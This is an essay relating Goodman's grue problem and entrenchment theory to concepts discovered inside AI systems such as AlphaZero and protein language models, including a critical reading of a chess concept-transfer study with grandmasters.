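# Projectibility of concepts discovered by superhuman AI systems

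## What did Goodman mean by a projectible predicate?

A predicate is a word or phrase that is true of some things and false of others, such as "green" or "conducts electricity". It is projectible if finding it true of some cases gives people reason to expect it to be true of others they have not examined. The term comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998), who noticed that many predicates fit every case seen so far but give no basis for predicting the next one. On his account, predicates become projectible through people's past use of them in generalizations.

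Goodman's account has trouble with distinctions that computers learn on their own. A program that plays chess better than any person may sort positions in a way nobody has ever had a word for, and a predicate nobody has used has no record of past use. Either such distinctions are unfit for generalization, which is hard to believe when the program keeps winning, or something besides the record can make them fit. What that something would have to do depends on the role the record plays in Goodman's theory.

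### Red marbles and a date

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past. Logic alone can't establish what will happen from what has happened, and he answered that repeated experience forms habits of expectation. Goodman thought Hume was on the right track but had not explained the hard part, which is why people form such habits about only a few of the endlessly many regularities in the past.

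Goodman (1946), in *A Query on Confirmation*, imagined drawing one marble a day from a bowl for ninety-nine days, ending on VE day in May 1945. Every marble was red, so most people would expect the hundredth to be red. Now let S be a predicate that is true of a marble if it is drawn by VE day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are also S. If ninety-nine red marbles make a red one likely next, then by the same reasoning ninety-nine S marbles make an S marble likely next, and an S marble drawn after VE day is not red.

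Goodman aimed this at Carl Hempel, Rudolf Carnap and two of their colleagues, who had just published formal definitions of when evidence confirms a hypothesis. These definitions depended only on logical form, and "all ninety-nine are R" has the same form as "all ninety-nine are S". Their systems required the basic predicates to be logically independent, which kept R and S out of the same language. Goodman replied that a language with S alone is just as admissible as one with R alone, and that in the language with S, the evidence formally confirms the wrong prediction.

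Goodman's other example uses no contrived predicate. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses, it seems an observer should be very confident that the next three will be non-red, non-red, red. But the degree of confirmation that the formal theory gives this prediction depends on how the observer describes the tosses, even though the evidence and the prediction stay the same. If the observer records each toss separately, as red or not, the theory multiplies the frequencies (2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3) and gives 4/27, about 15 percent. If the observer treats each run of three tosses as one object, all thirty-two objects so far have had the same pattern, and the degree of confirmation is 1.

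Goodman thought the theory could not be repaired by requiring observers to describe everything they saw, including the order of the tosses. If the ninety-six tosses had come out in a wholly irregular order, that whole sequence would count as one observed pattern, and the theory would give degree 1 to its exact repetition over the next ninety-six. A complete description would also include the unique date of each toss, so nothing could ever repeat. He concluded that people select some patterns from the past and leave others by "practical criteria that so far seem to have escaped discovery and formulation".

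### Grue and bleen

The predicates that made the problem famous came later, in Goodman's book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the definitions in a common form, with the year 2010 as the dividing date. With a date still to come, say the start of 2040, they come to this:

- A thing is *grue* exactly when someone observes it before 2040 and it is green, or nobody does and it is blue.
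- A thing is *bleen* exactly when someone observes it before 2040 and it is blue, or nobody does and it is green.

Grue does not involve any change of color. An emerald that someone looked at last week is green and therefore grue, and it will still be both after 2040. Green and grue differ only for stones that nobody has observed by then. If such a stone is green, it is bleen rather than grue.

Every emerald observed to date is green, which supports "all emeralds are green". (Jewelers reserve the word for green stones, but here "emerald" names a mineral that might have turned out some other color.) These emeralds were also all observed before 2040, so they are all grue, which supports "all emeralds are grue" with the same number of cases. For the first emerald found in 2041, one generalization predicts green and the other predicts blue.

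The natural protest is that "grue" has a date hidden in it and "green" does not. Goodman's answer was that this depends on where one starts. The four possible cases are these:

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Observed before 2040 | grue | bleen |
| Not observed before 2040 | bleen | grue |

Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would learn "green" through a definition: a thing is green exactly when it is grue and someone observes it before 2040, or it is bleen and nobody does. That definition is correct and mentions a date, so to this speaker "green" is the contrived predicate. The table can be read either way, and insisting that our reading is the right one assumes what the objection is meant to prove.

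The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a concept can depend on a position in time and still support legitimate inductions. For example, the Royal Mint switched British pennies from bronze to copper-plated steel in 1992, so "minted before 1992 and not magnetic, or minted later and magnetic" is a good predicate for sorting pennies, even though it has the same form as S. *A Query on Confirmation* had already shown that the difficulty can arise without any mention of time, as it does when S means "is red and is not marble number 100, or is not red and is marble number 100", where the numbers are only names.

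Two replies are stronger than the bare protest. Carnap tentatively suggested that purely qualitative properties are projectible and purely positional ones are not, and left mixed cases for later. This requires a list of simple properties, and a speaker of grue and bleen would write a different list. Richard Swinburne looked at how people test for properties rather than how they define them. A person can see that a thing is green without knowing the date, but nobody can tell that it is grue without knowing whether someone has observed it before 2040. This asymmetry is real, and redefinition does not remove it, but it concerns only what people can detect. It does not explain why properties that people can see without knowing the date should be better guides to unexamined cases.

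The puzzle also arises for numerical measurements. Suppose a scientist measures a quantity at x = 1, 2 and 3 and gets 2, 4 and 6. The rule y = 2x fits, but so does y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because the added product is zero at each measured point. At x = 4 the rules predict 8 and 14. For any finite set of measurements and any rule that fits them, we can construct a rival rule by adding a term that is zero at every measured point. "Grue" is the best known *gerrymandered rival*, meaning a predicate built to agree with another on all cases examined so far and to differ afterwards. More data rules out particular rivals. If grue is defined with 2010 as its date, "all emeralds are grue" is already false, because miners have since dug up plenty of green emeralds, but there is always another rival with a later date.

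### The rules of projection

Goodman's way out was to add a piece of evidence that everyone had ignored, the record of which predicates people have in fact generalized with. A hypothesis, for his purposes, has the form "all A are B". People *project* it when they adopt it after some of its cases have turned out true and while others remain unexamined. Three conditions must hold at the time:

- The hypothesis is *supported*: at least one examined case is positive, such as an emerald that turned out to be green.
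- It is *unviolated*: no examined case is negative.
- It is *unexhausted*: some cases are still unexamined. Once someone has checked every marble in the bowl, "all the marbles are red" is a summary, and there is nothing left to project it onto.

Both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" meet these conditions today, so Goodman chooses between them by *entrenchment*. A predicate is better entrenched than another if people have projected it, or some predicate true of exactly the same things, earlier and more often. Every actual projection counts, including those of hypotheses that later proved false or were silly from the start.

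The book's first edition turned this into several rules. In *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, Kahane (1965) offered counterexamples to the theory as a whole and to some of its essential parts, and concluded that entrenchment does not solve the riddle. Goodman acknowledged these criticisms in the front matter of a later edition. Meanwhile, Robert Schwartz, Israel Scheffler and Goodman (1970) had reduced the rules to one in *An Improvement in the Theory of Projectibility*.

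The revised theory considers only hypotheses that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted. Two of these *conflict* if neither follows from the other and they ascribe to some object two predicates of which only one really applies. A hypothesis *overrides* another if the two conflict, it is the better entrenched, and it conflicts with no hypothesis that is better entrenched still. (One hypothesis is better entrenched than another, roughly, when one of its two predicates has clearly the better record and the other has no worse a record than its counterpart.) From this come the verdicts:

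| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Projectible | Other hypotheses override every hypothesis that conflicts with it |
| Unprojectible | Some hypothesis overrides it |
| Nonprojectible | It conflicts with another hypothesis, and nothing overrides either of them |

The proviso about still better entrenched hypotheses is needed to stop a hypothesis that is itself overridden from overriding others. Suppose hypothesis A conflicts with B, and B conflicts with C, while A and C are compatible. Suppose also that A is the best entrenched and C the least. Without the proviso, B would override C even though A overrides B. With it, B does not override C, and C is projectible because it has no other rival.

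Both hypotheses about emeralds are supported, since jewelers and geologists have examined many emeralds and found them green, and hence also grue. Neither has a counterexample, and both have unexamined cases, because there are emeralds still in the ground. They conflict because an emerald that nobody observes before 2040 cannot be both green and grue. Both have the same subject, so the choice between them depends on whether "green" or "grue" is better entrenched. People have projected "green" about leaves, unripe fruit, copper roofs and much else for as long as they have had a word for it, while "grue" has hardly been used outside philosophy. No better entrenched hypothesis about emeralds conflicts with "all emeralds are green", so it overrides "all emeralds are grue", which is unprojectible. It overrides any other contrived rival in the same way, and is therefore projectible.

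Nonprojectible hypotheses fail in a different way. Suppose two assayists working on a new alloy each coin a predicate on the same morning. Both predicates fit all forty samples tested, but they disagree about the samples in an unopened crate. Nobody has ever projected either predicate, or any other predicate true of the same things, so neither hypothesis can override the other. If nothing else overrides them, Goodman's theory leaves the matter open until somebody opens the crate. Novelty alone does not disqualify a predicate, since a new one with no live rival passes. The lack of past projections matters when hypotheses conflict, and the recipe for building rivals can nearly always produce a conflict.

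### What entrenchment is not

Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate picks out, so an unfamiliar phrase can be well entrenched. "Element 79" may be strange to someone who has never seen a periodic table, but it is as well entrenched as "gold" because it is true of the same things and people have been projecting "gold" for millennia. "Third son" is a familiar phrase but poorly entrenched, because hardly anybody generalizes with it. One of Goodman's examples of an accidental truth was that all the men in a certain room are third sons, which gives no reason to think the next man to enter will be one. "All copper conducts electricity", by contrast, supports a prediction about the next piece of copper. A new predicate can also gain some entrenchment from a *parent predicate*, which applies to classes of things, including the class the new predicate picks out.

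Entrenchment does not prove that a projection will hold in the future, and Goodman thought such a proof was neither available nor needed. In his view, people justify a rule of deductive logic by showing that it fits the particular inferences they accept, and justify a particular inference by showing that it fits the rules. When the two conflict, they amend one or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) counts his description of this technique, later named "reflective equilibrium", among his important contributions. Goodman thought rules of induction should be justified in the same way. The theory of entrenchment describes which projections careful people accept, and it is a good theory if it matches their judgments.

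Goodman's appeal to entrenchment leaves many readers unsatisfied, with reason. If "green" has a long record of use and "grue" has none only because of an accident of language, it is odd to let that record settle what to expect of emeralds. Goodman more or less accepted this consequence. On his view, the entrenched predicates are right because they are entrenched, and they were not already right before people adopted them. There is some further support for "green", since anyone who had relied on a grue-like predicate whose date has since passed would have gone wrong when the date came, as the 2010 version shows. But "grue-like predicates fail when their date arrives" is itself a generalization from examined cases, and a skeptic can construct a grue-like alternative to it too. Other philosophers looked for a basis for projectibility beyond the record of past use. Some appealed to simplicity,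 and W. V. Quine argued that green things belong to a natural kind and grue things do not.

### Some terms from machine learning

A *neural network* is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units, with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. Training sets these numbers automatically, adjusting them slightly over a very large number of examples or practice games so that the outputs improve. When the trained network produces an answer for a case that was not part of its training, it is projecting in Goodman's sense, or something very close to it.

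Before the network gives its answer, each layer turns the case into a list of numbers, perhaps several thousand long. This list is the network's *internal representation* of the case at that layer, and one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each entry. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a *direction* in this space, so that the further a point lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept applies to the case. If h is the list for a case and v is the list that gives the direction, the case's score for the concept is the sum of the products of matching entries, h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …. The direction need not match a word in any human language. A *machine concept* is any distinction that a trained system represents internally and uses, whether or not people have a word for it.

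The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of the cases the system learned from. A *held-out test* uses cases that the developers kept out of training, so the system cannot have memorized the answers. These cases usually come from the same distribution, which limits what the test can detect. If developers held out a tenth of all the emeralds observed to date, and one system learned "green" and another learned "grue" from the rest, both would get every held-out emerald right.

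A *foundation model* is a large network that developers train once on broad data and other people then adapt to many tasks. The best-known ones learn from text. Scientific ones learn from data such as protein sequences, genomes or weather records, where much of what there is to learn has never been named.

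## Do AI systems have concepts that no human has ever used?

AI systems probably do have concepts that no human has ever used, but the best evidence comes from one small study of chess. Chess suits the question because people have been writing down what they know about the game for centuries, which gives a fair picture of the ideas they already have, and because game results show who plays better. Programs have also outplayed the best humans for a long time. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached that level by playing against itself, without learning from human games.

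Nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded humanlike play, but that doesn't guarantee that its concepts are new. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that many familiar human chess concepts can be recovered accurately from the program's network. A program can evidently arrive at human concepts by itself, so researchers looking for new ones have to rule out the familiar ones first.

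In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts that machines have and people lack, and to teach them to some of the best chess players in the world. They write M for what machines know and H for what people know, so they were looking for something in M − H. Their stock example is the 37th move of the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised both the commentators and Lee. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), covers the same experiment, but breaks down the results by concept and is more cautious about them.

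They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge". It is knowledge if someone can use it to solve a task, and a unit if it contains nothing irrelevant. This is a little stricter than the previous section's definition of a machine concept, because it excludes any distinction that AlphaZero uses but that nobody could pass on to another player, human or machine.

### How to get from a plan to a vector

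AlphaZero chooses moves with a network and a search working together. The network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search plays out many possible continuations, using those numbers to decide which to follow further, and builds up a tree of lines. AlphaZero then plays the first move of the line that comes out best. The same tree contains the lines it considered and rejected, and Schut and colleagues used the contrast between the two:

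1. They took positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. (A 75-point gap means that the stronger version would score about 60 percent against the weaker.) Whatever separates the two versions is something AlphaZero learned late in training, so it is unlikely to be elementary.
2. For each position they ran the search and picked out the best line and a worse one. They dropped pairs that the search rated about equal, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.
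3. They ran the positions along both lines through the network and recorded the internal representation of each position at one layer. Call these lists z₁⁺, z₂⁺, … for the chosen line and z₁⁻, z₂⁻, … for the rejected one.
4. They solved for a list of weights v that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected line at every step.

Many different lists of weights would satisfy the last condition, so they asked for the one with the smallest total size:

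minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … , such that v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every step t

Here v · z is the sum of the products of matching entries, as in the previous section. Minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to push most of the weights to exactly zero, which is how the method enforces the "unit" part of the definition. (The all-zero list satisfies these inequalities as written, so in practice the computation has to demand some positive gap.)

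Suppose a layer had only three units. At step one the chosen line gives (4, 5, 1) and the rejected line (2, 5, 2). At step two they give (5, 3, 0) and (3, 4, 0). The weights (1, 0, 0) score the chosen line higher at both steps, 4 against 2 and then 5 against 3. The weights (1, −1, −1) also score it higher at both steps, but their absolute values add up to 3 rather than 1. The method picks the weights with the smaller sum, which shows that the first unit alone is enough to separate the two plans. The real layers have up to 16,384 units, and the lines run many moves deep.

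Some plans aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these the inequality is reversed, because the chosen line keeps the concept low. Schut and colleagues also added rejected lines that branch off at later moves. Each one adds a constraint on v, which makes it less likely that the weights fit by luck or mix several ideas. Before looking for unknown concepts, they tested the method on known ones with human labels, and it found good vectors from little data.

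The procedure assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space. This assumption has held up fairly well across many networks, but the method would miss any concept that AlphaZero represents in a more complex way. It also looks for a single concept behind each plan, though a plan may well involve several.

### The filters for teachability and novelty

Many of the vectors this method produces are not useful. Some represent ideas that players already have, and others fit only the position they came from. The latter resemble Goodman's example of being a third son, a property whose presence in one man is no evidence that other men have it.

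The first filter tests whether a second program can learn the concept. Schut and colleagues searched for *prototypes*, which are positions where the concept's vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. Their student was the latest snapshot from AlphaZero's training that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20 percent of these positions. They trained the student to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. After 50 passes through this small training set, the student did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play training. This filter eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

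A weak player will learn something from any lesson by a strong one, so they also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with its preferred moves. Those students improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the students who had trained on such positions. Part of what the prototypes convey may therefore be general skill, and the gain doesn't prove that each set of prototypes carries a separate idea.

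The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, along with positions from grandmaster games, and computed the rank of each set of internal representations. The rank is the number of independent directions needed to describe the set, and they treat it informally as a stand-in for the number of concepts. At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main trunk, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. At layer 23, which feeds the choice of move, it was 6,771 against 6,544. The raw inputs had about the same rank (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for the humans), which counts against the explanation that AlphaZero's positions were more varied.

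A higher rank only suggests that there is something to find. To test an individual vector, they tried to rebuild it from directions that span the human games and then from directions that span AlphaZero's:

novelty of v = (error when rebuilding v from k human directions) − (error when rebuilding v from k AlphaZero directions)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every value of k they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Out of a thousand candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

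The score measures what appears in grandmasters' games, which is not quite the same as what grandmasters know. Players may understand an idea but rarely use it because opponents avoid the positions where it works, and such an idea could score as novel. The filter is a reasonable way to discard obviously familiar concepts, but I would not rely on it for more than that.

### Four world champions

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four of the surviving concepts, and no two players studied the same concept. In phase 1 they tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In phase 3 they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to phase 1 or phase 3, and the players were never told which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as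 correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6% |

The fourth row contains an error, because 7 of 15 would be a rise of 9 points, not the reported 6. Seven of 16 would give 6, so the 15 is probably a misprint. In total, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51 or 52, or from a quarter to nearly half.

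In a puzzle for one of the concepts, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker, so the detour helps White even though it looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade, and have the better position. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing after that trade. The grandmaster solved 0 of 4 puzzles before studying this concept and 2 of 4 afterward, and described the idea in another of its puzzles as useful but "not natural".

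Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas in chess. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero is novel in how it combines such ideas and in which positions it applies them. They admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The vector groups the puzzles, and the players seem to learn something from them, but nobody has defined the concept.

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 (the typical size of the chance error in that average), which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. An average of 0.85 over 13 concepts is a net gain of 11 puzzles. Two concepts lost at least one puzzle each, so the eight that improved must have gained at least 13 between them. Even if those gains were spread as evenly as possible,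 the standard error would be about 0.32. In that best case, the improvement would still pass a conventional significance test, but by a much smaller margin.

The lack of a control group for the grandmasters is a bigger problem. The student network was compared with students trained on random positions, but the study describes no grandmasters who spent the same time on AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. After a dozen puzzles whose answers are all strange quiet moves, a strong player might just start looking for them. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level search for non-obvious ideas anyway. They may be right, but this is a guess about four people, and a control group would have tested it.

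Scoring players by their agreement with AlphaZero is sensible when AlphaZero is the stronger player, but it also has a weakness: players get no credit for an equally good alternative, and they get credit for finding the right move for the wrong reason. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and want a larger study before drawing statistical conclusions. The experiment is decent evidence that AlphaZero has ideas that world champions had not been using in these positions, and weaker evidence that the champions learned those ideas from one or two afternoons of puzzles.

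### Eyes and proteins

Machines have also learned new distinctions in science, where they concern the world rather than a game. In the best-known case, Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye. Among other things, it learned to tell with high accuracy whether the eye belonged to a man or a woman, which eye doctors could not do even though they look at such photographs every day. "Male" and "female" are deeply entrenched predicates, so the prediction itself involved no new concept. The novelty was in whatever pattern the network used to make it, which no doctor had been using.

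Delavari and colleagues (2023) later looked for the pattern in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained a network and studied visualizations of the image regions that influenced its answers. These suggested possible differences between men's and women's eyes, which they tested on separate photographs, and they retested the ones that passed on another set. A few passed both tests. Men's eyes had, on average, longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. They then taught these differences to ophthalmologists, who had started at chance level and got significantly better at telling men's eyes from women's.

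People seem to have learned a concept from a machine here, but the tests show only that the features differ between the sexes. The network may rely on something else as well or instead. The features themselves were also familiar. Doctors already had words for vessels, branches and dark patches, but they had never used this combination to sort eyes by sex, much as grandmasters had never combined their familiar ideas in AlphaZero's way.

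Protein models give researchers far more candidates for concepts that no human has used. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting amino acids that have been hidden from it. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained a *sparse autoencoder* on the internal representations of one such model, ESM-2. A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few features from a very large set. They compared these features with biologists' labels in protein databases. Many matched something known, such as a binding site or a structural motif. Others were consistent in what they responded to but matched no label.

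An unmatched feature might be new biology, known biology that nobody entered in the database, or a by-product of the autoencoder. The database is an incomplete list of what biologists know, and Simon and Zou themselves used features to fill in labels it was missing. Telling these possibilities apart requires testing the feature in a laboratory, or at least asking a specialist in that family of proteins.

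### Concepts or stand-ins for concepts

Some philosophers would object to calling any of this a "concept". Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, starts from an undemanding account, on which even animals can have concepts. Suppose a dog treats a second dog as a hunting partner on some days and as a threat on others, and always treats a third dog as a threat. The first dog can then apply "threat" to different individuals and apply different labels to the same individual. On this account, the core of having concepts is this kind of recombination, along with the ability to represent things that are not present.

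He still does not credit neural networks with concepts. There is little evidence that they are conscious, and he thinks conscious experience sometimes matters to how concepts work, as when someone draws a conclusion from an imagined triangle. Networks also make mistakes that a creature with the concept would not make. He calls what they have *functional concept proxies*. These are substructures that give a network abilities equal to or better than those that concepts give people, but they break down in some circumstances in ways that show they are stand-ins for concepts.

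Boge's problem takes its name from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner's posture. Machine learning researchers use the name for networks that succeed by picking up subtle quirks of their data that don't hold elsewhere. Boge worries about the reverse case, in which a network trained on a huge and poorly understood dataset does well because it has picked up features that do generalize, but no human has a concept for those features or can even identify them. People could then use the network to make predictions without understanding why they succeed, and the network couldn't explain its findings to anyone.

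In a 2020 contest among methods for predicting protein structure, the program AlphaFold2 came within experimental accuracy on two-thirds of the test cases. Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, an online protein-folding project, who had said earlier that year that AlphaFold improved prediction without directly adding to anyone's understanding of how sequence relates to structure.

It matters little for projectibility whether we call these things concepts or proxies, because a predicate in Goodman's sense only has to be true of some things and false of others, and a proxy is. Boge's warning about breakdowns matters more. If a proxy doesn't match the feature it stands for in some unusual cases, it is a different predicate, and people who generalize with one while thinking of the other will make mistakes in those cases.

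### The difficulty of establishing novelty

In Goodman's theory, "element 79" inherits the record of past projections of "gold" because the two predicates are true of the same things. By this standard, a direction in a network is new only if nobody has ever projected any predicate true of the same things. To know that, we would have to know what the direction is true of, including in cases nobody has examined.

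Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, doubts that present methods can determine whether AI systems have concepts that no human has ever used. One method compares the parts of an image that activate a unit in the network with a fixed list of concepts. Its developers concluded that a network that had learned to classify airfields and hangars had also formed the concept of an airplane. But the method can only return concepts on the list, and the right one may not be there. Letting a person name the concept removes that limit, but the same patch of image fits many descriptions. Räz points out that where we see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

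A third method lets users define a concept by supplying examples, then finds the matching direction. Räz objects that any set of examples leaves the concept's meaning open. This is Goodman's problem again, applied to a network instead of emeralds. However many images we collect that activate a unit, "airplane" and "shiny tube with bars" may both fit all of them but differ on the next one.

Räz discusses only concepts that people can grasp, and the problem is worse for concepts they can't. He suggests combining methods that have different weaknesses and testing them on artificial datasets where the intermediate concepts are already labeled. Both suggestions are sound for finding concepts like "fur" or "paw", but nobody can label a dataset with a concept that no human has. Schut and colleagues avoid the need for a fixed list of concepts by deriving each vector from AlphaZero's own choices,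 but they still presented each concept to the grandmasters as a handful of puzzles. Four examples fit many different ideas, so a player who solves two of the next four may have learned a similar concept instead of AlphaZero's.

Some machine concepts may also be impossible for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to humans. They conjecture that humans can nonetheless understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalize well, and they call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. A concept that no amount of teaching could convey would be evidence against the principle if a network used that concept to generalize. They argue that explaining networks from the inside is hopeless unless the conjecture is true, which is a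 reason to hope it is true but not evidence for it. The grandmasters' results favor it slightly, but they were unlikely to count against it because the first filter had already removed every concept that the student network could not learn.

People can understand a finding and still disagree about whether it was new. Suppose a company announces that its model has discovered an enzyme, and a laboratory replies that it had been studying the enzyme for years and had described its unpublished results to the model. If the laboratory is right, people already had at least part of the knowledge, but a comparison with published work might not reveal this. Settling the dispute would require laboratory notebooks and records of what the researchers told the model. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether a direction inside a network represents a concept that no human has used.

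## Can a concept with no human past acquire a projection history?

Goodman's rules allow a new predicate to be projected as long as no other hypothesis conflicts with the one that uses it. This is little help with a machine concept, because anyone can easily construct a gerrymandered rival to it. We then have to use the rules to choose between two predicates that nobody has ever projected.

### Two new concepts in conflict

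Suppose AlphaZero has a concept that sorts a certain family of chess positions into two groups. Call the positions that have the concept C. People have examined ten thousand positions in this family, and every C position turned out to favor White while none of the others did. Now let C* match C on those ten thousand positions and be its opposite everywhere else, so that a position nobody has examined is C* exactly when it is not C. Each concept comes with two rules:

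| Concept | Positions that have it | All other positions |
|---|---|---|
| C | All C positions favor White | No position outside C favors White |
| C* | All C* positions favor White | No position outside C* favors White |

All four rules have positive cases, no counterexamples and plenty of cases left to examine, so all four are candidates for projection. Take a new position that is not C. By the second rule for C, it does not favor White. But the position is C*, so by the first rule for C* it does favor White. These two rules conflict, and Goodman's test is which of them has the better entrenched predicates. "Favors White" and "does not favor White" are about equal, since chess players use both all the time. C and C* have no record at all. Neither rule overrides the other, and unless something else overrides one of them, both are nonprojectible. The remaining two rules conflict in the same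 way over any new position that is C. (This assumes that neither concept gains entrenchment from a parent predicate.)

The second column is needed because the rules "all C positions favor White" and "all C* positions favor White" do not conflict. They concern different new positions, so someone who looked only at those two rules could accept both. Since every new position is either C or C*, they would then conclude that every new position favors White.

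So entrenchment doesn't help a player decide whether to play White in the new position. Almost anyone would readily choose between C and C*, but Goodman's theory ranks them equally.

### A new concept against an old rule

Entrenchment does settle the matter when C conflicts with a rule that people already use, always in favor of the old rule. Suppose players hold that White never stands better after giving up the queen for only a knight and a bishop, and nobody has seen an exception. Then a new position fits this description and is also C. Players have generalized about lost queens for centuries and nobody has generalized about C, so the old rule overrides the rule about C and makes it unprojectible, which is a worse status than it had against C*. This is so whether or not AlphaZero is right about the position, and however much better than people it plays.

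Goodman's theory drops a hypothesis once it has a counterexample, so the old rule is eliminated if analysis shows that White is better in this position. But chess teaching has many narrower rules that could replace it, and each overrides C until it has a counterexample of its own. When C conflicts with an established rule, the theory therefore lets us prefer C only after someone has found the answer and we no longer need a prediction.

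A bias toward old rules is often sensible, since most strange new generalizations are wrong. It is a drawback here because a stronger player's concept is mainly useful in positions where it contradicts what weaker players believe.

### Training as a projection history

Perhaps C has a projection history that isn't human. During training, AlphaZero's network estimated the outcome of a position, the game ended, and the training procedure adjusted the network. This cycle repeated over millions of games. It closely resembles projection, because the network made each prediction before the result was known, with some cases already examined and others still to come. C has no name, but this doesn't matter, because entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate picks out.

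Training also eliminated every rival that matched C at first and then reversed during the training period. If the network had used a concept that reversed after the first million games, for example, it would have started to mispredict in the next game, and the adjustments would have pushed it back toward C.

The rivals that reverse later remain, and they are a serious problem. A concept that matches C on every training position and differs elsewhere would have produced the same predictions and corrections. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that this problem defeats Goodman's theory even for human words. To count past uses of the class of green things, one must know that people have been talking about that class. But everything people have correctly called "green" up to now is also grue. The record of use fits both classes equally well, so it can't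 show which is entrenched.

Dorst connects this to a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. The puzzle concerns someone who has only added numbers smaller than 57. An operation called "quus" gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. When this person first works out 68 + 57, what makes 125 the right answer, rather than 5? Every sum the person has done fits both operations, and any rule they might cite ("count the two heaps together") uses words that can be reinterpreted in the same way. Dorst says that if some fact settles that the person meant plus, a similar fact should separate green from grue, and that fact would do what Goodman used entrenchment to do.

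AlphaZero's concept is easier to check than a human speaker's because the finished network is a fixed calculation. Anyone can feed it a new position and see whether the score for the concept is high or low. That shows whether the finished network uses C or C*, but not which one earlier versions used. Each adjustment during training changed the calculation a little, and probably also changed which positions score high. In Goodman's theory, two predicates share a record of projections only if they are true of exactly the same things. On a strict reading, the millions of predictions therefore belong to a long series of slightly different concepts, and C itself has only those made since the last adjustment. Human concepts drift too, so a strict reading would leave most words without their records, and a fair one would probably count predictions made with closely related concepts.

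Even then, the network's use of C is a poor reason to prefer it. Dorst considers someone who tries to solve Goodman's problem by listing the projectible predicates. A correct list would pick out the right predicates, but the solution would be trivial. A network's set of concepts is a list of this kind.

It is also doubtful whether these training steps are projections in Goodman's sense. The network never adopts a hypothesis about C. It outputs move probabilities and an estimate of the result, and training adjusts C only through its effect on those outputs, so other parts of the network could compensate for errors in C. Goodman's rules also cover only generalizations of the form "all A are B", which a single counterexample eliminates. AlphaZero learns something closer to "C positions tend to go well".

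It is also unclear whose projections count. Dorst describes entrenchment as a history of use in "our linguistic community", and a program that plays against itself is at best an unusual member of that community. Goodman's view leaves some room to count the program's uses. Dorst points out that Goodman called his line between projective and other uses inexact, and that in a later reply to critics Goodman treated tradition of use in general as what matters. But if a program's uses count, a concept can become entrenched very easily. Anyone could set a computer to make a billion predictions with C* overnight, and C* would soon have more projections behind it than most human words.

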